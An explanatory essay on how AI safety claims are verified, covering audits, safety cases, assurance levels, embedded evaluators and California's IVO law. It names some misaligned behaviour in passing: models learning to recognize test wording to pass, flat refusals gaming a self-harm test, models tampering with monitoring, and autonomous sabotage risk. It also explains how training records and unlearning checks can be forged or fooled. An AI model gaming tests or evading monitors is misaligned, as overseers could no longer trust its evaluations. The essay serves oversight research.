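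A dishonest developer could therefore replace each batch in its training record that contained the disputed data with a batch that lacked the data but would have moved the parameters in nearly the same way. The forged record would lead to nearly the same model, so the developer could leave its model untouched and present the record as proof that it had never trained on the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can make that an auditor could check is that it ran a particular unlearning procedure designed to allow outside scrutiny.

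Later work has narrowed part of this argument. Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same parameters. Every training step they sampled met the conditions, including steps that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. The results differed because the earlier method accepted a near match. Baluta and colleagues found that small mismatches grow until they are visible as training continues.

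An auditor with saved copies of the model from throughout training could therefore catch some forgeries by repeating the training steps very precisely. But chips often give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the auditor has to allow some error, and a forger can try to stay within it. The auditor also needs the training record, not just the final parameters.

Checking the procedure also has weaknesses. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024), Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed two unlearning methods that retain information from the data they are meant to remove, yet pass the main kinds of check, including one in which the verifier reproduces the training. A verifier who only reads the developer's account afterwards can be misled, so it would be safer to record the process as it happens, in a form the developer can't later change.

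Whether a scheme should check procedures or results depends on its goal. If a person has a legal right to have their data removed, the verifier has to check the procedure, because the removal itself is what matters. If the goal is to ensure that a model can't help make a weapon, the model's origins matter less than its abilities, which testers can examine directly.

Even then, a test of the finished model is better at proving failure than success. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge. For one leading method, further training on ten unrelated examples brought most of the knowledge back. A verifier who had only asked the models questions would have passed them. Testers who recover the knowledge show that it was still there, but if they fail, someone else may still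 succeed.

A check on procedures can be more useful when researchers have measured what those procedures achieve. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the data before training models on it. The models resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about such threats. They could still use dangerous information that a user put into the prompt. Checking that a developer had filtered its data this way would have some value, because experiments have shown what the filtering does and where it stops working.

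### A heart drug that passed its test

Disasters are too rare to give useful statistics, so supporters of checking results can propose counting warning signs, which are more common. Airlines investigate near misses as well as crashes, and an AI regulator could count blocked attacks or safeguards that failed without causing harm. But it is hard to know whether reducing the warning signs also reduces the harm.

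Cardiologists learned this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them, reasonably believing this would save lives.

In the trial, researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned the patients for whom it worked either to stay on the drug or to take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 percent). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

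The drugs had passed their test in all of those patients. The measurements were accurate, and extra beats did predict death. But suppressing the beats did not remove whatever made these patients likely to die, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms. In the terms used for verification schemes, the treatment met its target of suppressing extra beats but set back its goal of preventing deaths.

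An AI developer could make the same mistake with refusals. Models that refuse more harmful requests in tests may tend to be safer, but training a model to refuse more test questions won't necessarily make it safer. The model may learn to recognize the wording of the questions, or become so unhelpful that users switch to one with weaker safeguards. To find out whether more refusals reduce harm, someone has to change the refusal rate deliberately and measure the effect.

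CAST could settle its question with about 1,500 patients because deaths were common. If only 1 in 10,000 patients on the placebo had died, detecting the same relative increase would have taken about 270,000 patients. AI researchers can run this kind of experiment for frequent harms, such as bad medical advice or leaks of personal data. For catastrophes, they will have to rely on warning signs, and CAST is a reason to test the link between each sign and the harm wherever they can.

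### Do checks of procedures improve results?

Many industries check procedures, but there is little good evidence on whether these checks work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries to draw lessons for AI, but it studied who carries out the audits and did not directly measure how effective they are. Hospitals and workplaces have better data, because patients die and workers get hurt often enough for researchers to count.

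#### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, need either accreditation from an approved private body or an inspection by a state agency. About three quarters pay for private accreditation, mostly from The Joint Commission. Its inspectors look mainly at a hospital's structures and processes, and less at what happens to patients.

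*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used 4.2 million Medicare admissions to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and illnesses, and for hospital features such as size and location.

| Result | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
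| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. For medical conditions, mortality was slightly lower at accredited hospitals, but the p-value of 0.03 did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that they had set in advance because they were making four main comparisons. Setting that threshold was good practice, but the result doesn't show that the difference is zero. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, and if the true difference were 0.4 points, accredited hospitals would have 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

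The study suggests that private accreditation adds little to a state inspection. Because every hospital in the study had to pass one or the other, it can't show how hospitals would perform with no inspection.

The hospitals also differed greatly in size. About 93 percent of the state-inspected ones had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of those accredited by The Joint Commission, and adjustments may not fully correct for that. Lam and colleagues expected any remaining bias to favor the accredited hospitals, which tend to have more resources. That makes it less likely that bias hid a clear benefit of accreditation, although unmeasured differences in how sick the patients were could have made the accredited hospitals look worse.

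In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) defended accreditation by noting that 135 of 170 published studies with statistical analyses had favorable findings and 4 had negative ones. He argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That standard is fair to accreditors, but it doesn't help a patient who chose an accredited hospital hoping it would improve their chance of survival. If accreditation isn't designed to reduce deaths, patients should know that.

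Studies from other countries disagree. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and 5 did not. A Korean study of heart attacks, *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, found somewhat fewer deaths at accredited hospitals but no improvement in readmissions or length of stay. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant overall benefit and a possible increase in deaths. Accreditation evidently means different things in different places, so the category is too broad for anyone to say whether accreditation works.

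The Joint Commission inspects US hospitals without warning, so *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) could compare patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. At 1,984 hospitals, 7.03 percent of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points overall and 0.38 points in major teaching hospitals, and the death rate went back up after the inspectors left.

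If the smaller difference had applied to all 1.46 million patients admitted in the other weeks, about 1,750 more of them would have lived. Staff apparently knew how to provide slightly safer care and did so while someone was watching, which looks like a gap between policy and practice. But what they did differently is unclear. Infections and the other safety measures in the study didn't change significantly, so a verifier relying on them would have missed the improvement.

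#### Workplace inspections

The evidence for workplace inspections is stronger, partly because California chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in high-injury industries with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected, using data from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no sign of harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

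The study was not quite a randomized trial. According to a US Department of Labor review, the researchers didn't know the full list from which the state had randomly chosen firms to inspect, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. The review rated the causal evidence as moderate. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the change.

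The same three researchers later studied a federal program that randomly assigned inspections among some of the country's most dangerous workplaces, where injury rates were two to four times the average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction that is very close to the California figure. Together with the 20 percent reduction that followed certification to the OHSAS 18001 safety standard, these studies are strong evidence that checking procedures and working conditions can improve safety.

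#### What carries over to AI

When earlier research on results has shown that a procedure works, an inspector only has to check that people follow it. Workplace inspectors know that a machine without a guard can take off a finger, so they can reduce the danger by getting a guard fitted, without waiting for an accident. Microbiologists have established how much heat kills *Salmonella*, so food inspectors can check cooking temperatures.

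Few AI safety procedures have that kind of support. Filtering training data has some, but for many others, such as review by a safety committee, there is little evidence on how much they reduce the chance of serious harm. A verifier can still check these procedures, but a pass should raise a relying party's confidence much less. A scheme could also reasonably give more credit for tested procedures, which would give developers a reason to pay for the experiments.

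The Joint Commission study supports unannounced checks and, where possible, continuous ones. If behavior improves for a week and then slips back, an announced annual visit will mostly measure how well a company prepares for visits. AI companies keep detailed electronic records, so a verifier could sample records from randomly chosen days instead of relying on what staff do during a visit.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, because the California study had 818 workplaces and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A regulator could instead randomize within companies, for example by choosing which products or internal uses of a model get an extra inspection, and then compare how often safeguards fail. This could show whether inspections have any effect, though not whether they prevent catastrophes.

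### Safety cases

Some industries try to combine the two kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer starts with a claim about the result, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each one with evidence. The nuclear, rail and military aviation industries have used safety cases for years.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make for the safety of its model. The developer could argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop the model if it tried, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned people's trust. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working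 as models become more capable.

For the biological weapons example, the main claim might be that releasing a model would not meaningfully help anyone make a weapon. The developer could support it with three smaller claims:

- Skilled testers with a month of access couldn't get usable help past the safeguards.
- Staff watch for new methods of attack and can block one within two days.
- An attacker couldn't do serious damage in those two days.

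The first claim rests on a tested result and the second mostly on procedures. The third connects them to the goal and may well be the weakest. If an attacker can get complete instructions in an hour, blocking the method two days later is too late. A checklist could include the first two claims without covering whether the method would be blocked in time.

The main advantage of a safety case is that the developer must explain why meeting the target should achieve the goal, and a reviewer can then challenge the explanation. In the earlier example of the compute limit, nobody was responsible for comparing the limit with the danger. A safety case also leaves the developer free to choose its methods, as a management-based rule does.

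However, an argument becomes less reliable as it depends on more claims. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 percent. With ten, it is 60 percent. Backup safeguards can improve these odds, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. The calculation also leaves out any danger nobody thought of.

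That omission is the main weakness. The developer writes the case, usually after deciding that it wants to release the system, and then looks for evidence that the system is safe. A reviewer given a well-organized document will tend to check the claims in it and may not notice a missing one. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns that this invites confirmation bias and recommends that engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. A scheme could pay a separate team to write the opposing case, but that team would need nearly as much access and expertise as the developer.

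In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

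## What do audits of leading AI developers check?

An auditor who asked only whether the Nimrod had a completed safety case would have passed it. Audits of AI developers can go wrong in the same way, because an auditor might be testing any of three claims:

- **Adherence:** the developer followed its own safety framework.
- **Adequacy:** the framework meets the standard that competent outsiders would set.
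- **Acceptable risk:** the danger that remains is low enough to tolerate.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test every model for hacking ability before public release, and they always do. The developer has adhered to its framework, but the framework is inadequate if staff use each new model inside the company for months before those tests, because the model could do harm during that time.

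Now suppose the developer moves the tests earlier and adds the best monitoring anyone knows how to build. Outside experts might call that framework adequate. But if the monitoring still misses one serious attack in five, the remaining risk may be too high, and the safe choice would be not to run the model.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable also takes more than technical skill. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people equals 100 expected deaths a year. An auditor may be able to estimate such a risk roughly, but has no special authority to decide whether the benefits of AI justify it.

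A developer can also be right that a risk is acceptable but wrong about whether its models have crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had published in August about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

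In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had written a risk report would have missed these problems.

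### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues give the most detailed plan for such audits. They define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous process in which outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards include the company's own policies, the law and industry best practices, so an audit checks both whether the developer follows its policies and whether those policies are adequate.

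The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that every incident outside the list either did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. They deliberately leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practice.

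They want auditors to look at the company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Auditors who look only at the public model can overlook a riskier internal one, as noted earlier, and they can make other abstraction errors too:

- They test a model in one configuration, and the company later loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- They find each component safe, but the components are dangerous in combination.
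- They confirm that the public product is secure, while a thief could copy the model from a poorly protected training system and run it without any safeguards.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor saw and how far to trust the conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
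|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model, read some internal documents and interview key staff | There were no glaring problems in the system examined, if the company's statements are true | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
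| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any process, continuous monitoring | The company's safety claims are very likely true, and it has no major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has every intention of cheating | Entirely new methods of evasion |

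They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was available. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if investment started soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies.

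One of the first AAL-1 audits, in their view, was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models taking actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts of the argument, including an unredacted version, and assessed it. (Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR.)

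### Does a higher level mean a better target?

Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-3 improves the audit's coverage by expanding it from one system to the whole company. An AAL-3 auditor would probably find a dangerous model that staff used only internally, whereas an AAL-1 auditor could not.

But a higher level mostly adds confidence. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, and this example is arguably the closest to a real danger. At AAL-2 the auditor confirms that the company followed its release rules, at AAL-3 that no hidden training run exceeded an agreed threshold, and at AAL-4 that the company respected agreed restrictions on further training. The last three findings are harder to fake, but their value depends on whether the rules and thresholds are good.

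Suppose a framework keeps risk acceptably low 70 percent of the time when a company follows it, and never when the company doesn't. An auditor who is 80 percent sure that the company followed the framework can be 56 percent confident (0.8 × 0.7) that the risk is low. A much more expensive audit might make the auditor 99 percent sure, but would raise confidence that the risk is low to only 69 percent. No audit of adherence could raise it above 70 percent. The cheaper audit, combined with a framework that works 90 percent of the time, would raise it to 72 percent.

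Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing can't substitute for good rules. They write that companies need meaningful safety standards to be audited against, and that auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. An audit's level doesn't guarantee either, so the audit report should state which claim was tested as prominently as the level.

### What the laws make checkable

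California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. An auditor or a prosecutor can therefore check clearly whether a developer has done so, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law contains much less about whether the frameworks are adequate. A developer can even change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

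Illinois's SB 315 also relies on a framework that the developer writes, so an auditor checking compliance with the law would again mainly test whether the developer follows its own framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. It calls these laws necessary steps but says they do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

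Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to define in advance how much risk they would accept, justify that choice, and decide before release whether a model's risk is within it. They also agree to review regularly whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they followed it, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

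An official who reads a developer's report under the code can therefore question both the standard and the developer's compliance with it. The developer still writes the first draft of that standard, and two companies may set different limits for the same danger.

The laws also differ in which dangers they cover. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behavior and information security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 even if its chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves.

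### A proposal to examine both

ARI wants the federal government to check separately whether a developer is following its published framework ("compliance assurance") and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards ("adequacy assurance"). The proposal covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

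Government staff would assess both compliance and adequacy at first. Accredited private verifiers might later take over some of the compliance work, but ARI would always keep adequacy judgments with the government because they shape future rules. Examiners would test the models and inspect the company's practices, since each can reveal problems the other misses. For example, a test might show that a model had crossed a danger threshold and nobody had responded, while an inspection might show that the company had skipped a test.

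Acceptable risk gets less attention, although ARI does not ignore it. Examiners who saw an imminent risk of severe harm would have to report it even if neither the federal standards nor the company's framework addressed it. Senior officials could then halt the activity for 72 hours, but would need to petition a court to extend the halt.

The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on good federal standards. If regulators don't know which precautions work, they may set a minimum that every framework meets and that prevents very little. ARI proposes updating the standards regularly and never lowering them, which should stop companies from weakening them but doesn't ensure that the first version is good.

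Even so, published standards would improve on the situation ARI describes, in which the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Developers can't prepare for a test like that, and outsiders can't judge whether passing it means anything.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Most of this work concerns adherence, but an evaluator who can watch a model during training may also see dangers that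 the framework doesn't mention.

Within a week, Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test models and their safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic said, however, that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, this arrangement could not reach AAL-3, which requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

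METR followed on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, which was already working with the company, and said Anthropic was in early talks with others.

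OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

All of this is voluntary, and a company can withdraw the access it has granted. Both developers have agreed to some form of outside evaluation, but neither has to accept the evaluators' recommendations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed making audits and embedded evaluators part of federal legislation.

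### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious result of this kind of access so far. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research. The answers matter because AI that speeds up its own development could leave less time to find and fix dangers.

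METR worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The work was similar in length and depth to an AAL-2 audit, but METR was answering a narrow question, not auditing the whole company.

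It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates behind this, which use Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

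| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and found no bottleneck on progress (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It also warned that the speedup might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speedup.

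#### What readers couldn't check

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, say where Anthropic had used its right to redact, and tell readers which findings depended on the missing material.

The published estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so on their own they are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling. METR's case for a figure of about 2 also drew on evidence that outsiders could not examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

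METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different answer from the same data. Readers who trust METR's skill and independence should still take its conclusion seriously, but they are relying on METR's judgment because they can't repeat the analysis.

The access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and confidential reports that no outsider could have found. The public report, released in August, put the boost that AI gave Anthropic's research at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the main indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97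 times, and judged that the public report understated what was happening.

An auditor who checked only whether the company's public statement matched the central estimate would have approved it, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the statement would still have misled readers. METR caught the problem because it could also examine what the evidence showed.

### Why developers may prefer audits of procedures

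Developers have two reasonable arguments for limiting auditors to checking procedures, one of which is confidentiality. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A statement that the company followed its release rules reveals much less than a measurement of what its best model can do.

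That is a good reason to limit what auditors publish but a weak one to limit what they test, since they need confidential records to check procedures too. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. They suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. If a regulator had received METR's full report, it could have checked the evidence that readers couldn't see.

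The other argument is that nobody has agreed how safe is safe enough. Two competent auditors should agree on whether an executive signed a form, but they might disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 risk is tolerable. A developer could fairly object to failing an audit because of one evaluator's personal tolerance for risk. According to Anthropic, there were also no standards as of September for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

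But an auditor can estimate a risk without deciding whether it is acceptable. If the auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, a government that tolerates 1 in 100 would accept the risk, and one that insists on 1 in a million would not. METR reported its estimate of acceleration in a similar way, giving a range and its reasons for doubt. A developer that releases a model has already decided that the risk is acceptable, so if auditors don't estimate the risk, the only judgment of it comes from the company that profits from the release.

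Auditors can also test a safeguard before anyone agrees how well it has to work. METR has done this at OpenAI and Anthropic by red-teaming the systems each company uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

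## Can governments set the outcome and leave the checking to private verifiers?

An auditor can estimate how risky a model is, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In one popular proposal, the government makes that decision by setting outcomes that AI systems must meet. It then licenses private expert bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether the systems meet them.

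Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsors the plan, describes roughly these steps:

1. The government states the outcomes it wants, such as a level of risk, after hearing from the public.
2. It licenses several competing IVOs.
3. Each IVO writes technical criteria for judging whether a system achieves the outcomes.
4. A developer that wants verification applies to an IVO.
5. A system that passes gets a seal, and perhaps some protection from lawsuits.

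Before the idea had its current name, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules, and that companies regulating themselves don't answer to voters. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which developers that joined would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Fathom's plan is also voluntary.

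Fathom argues, probably correctly, that private experts can update their tests as fast as the technology changes, which a legislature can't. But an IVO that turns an outcome into a test also decides what level of safety is enough, unless the government has already set it.

### From an outcome to a test

Suppose a state licenses IVOs to check chatbots and asks for "an acceptable risk of self-harm content". A tester can't apply that phrase to a model. Someone first has to decide which replies count as harmful, which users to worry about, whether to test single messages or long conversations, and how many failures to allow. Two competent IVOs could reasonably choose these criteria:

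| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1,000 single messages asking for methods of self-harm | 200 long conversations with testers who play distressed teenagers |
| What counts as a failure | The model describes a method | A clinician judges that the model made the danger worse, for example by cutting the user off |
| Pass mark | Fewer than 10 failures | Fewer than 10 failures |

A model that answered every mention of self-harm with a flat refusal would get a perfect score from verifier A and might fail most of verifier B's conversations. The state's wording doesn't settle which verifier is right or what the pass mark should be. If a million distressed people talk to the chatbot each week and 1 percent get a harmful reply, that is 10,000 people a week, and nobody in government has said whether that is acceptable.

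If the required outcome is that AI-written code does not expose people to attack, one IVO might run an automated scanner over the code and another might pay hackers to break into the finished program. The scanner would probably catch a password left in the code but could easily miss a mistake in the rules about who may see which records.

These tests measure how a model behaves during testing. They don't count people who came to harm or programs that criminals broke into, so they don't check outcomes in the ordinary sense. Test behavior is closer to the outcome than a review of paperwork is, but someone still has to show that models with better scores do less harm. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. It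 adds that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise.

A government could keep more of the decision by stating the outcome precisely. It might require that, when users say they are thinking of suicide, a panel of clinicians rates fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies as dangerous. IVOs could then compete over how to find the dangerous replies, but not over how many to allow. But officials would need some of the expertise that the plan was supposed to let them do without.

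### What California passed

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is the best-known IVO law. The bill changed so much before it became law that the final text leaves out the first step of the IVO model.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records successive versions of the bill. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers whose plans ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

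By June 2026, the bill would have had the state write the standards itself. According to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version, a new state commission would have published "advanced safety standards" that required "demonstrable outcomes". The standards would have included criteria for whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. These terms are still vague, but the commission would have had to turn them into published standards.

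The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, infrastructure and every other use of AI. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the state-written standards. The legislature passed the bill on August 30.

The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how to choose IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has skilled staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The law doesn't set an outcome or require the agency to set one, and it doesn't require developers to hire an IVO.

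The only kind of audit the law defines, a "covered AI audit", is also a process check. It assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO may test models too, but the law sets no safety level to test them against.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars anyone unregistered from conducting covered audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that OpenAI belongs to, opposed them.

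The Business Software Alliance (2026) pointed out in its letter on SB 813 that the law contains no meaningful criteria for judging whether an applicant's benchmarks and methods are technically sound. Companies that want to avoid audits have an obvious interest in making this criticism, but the law's text supports it. The agency could fix much of the problem by requiring applicants to show that their tests have predicted real failures, and nothing in the law prevents this.

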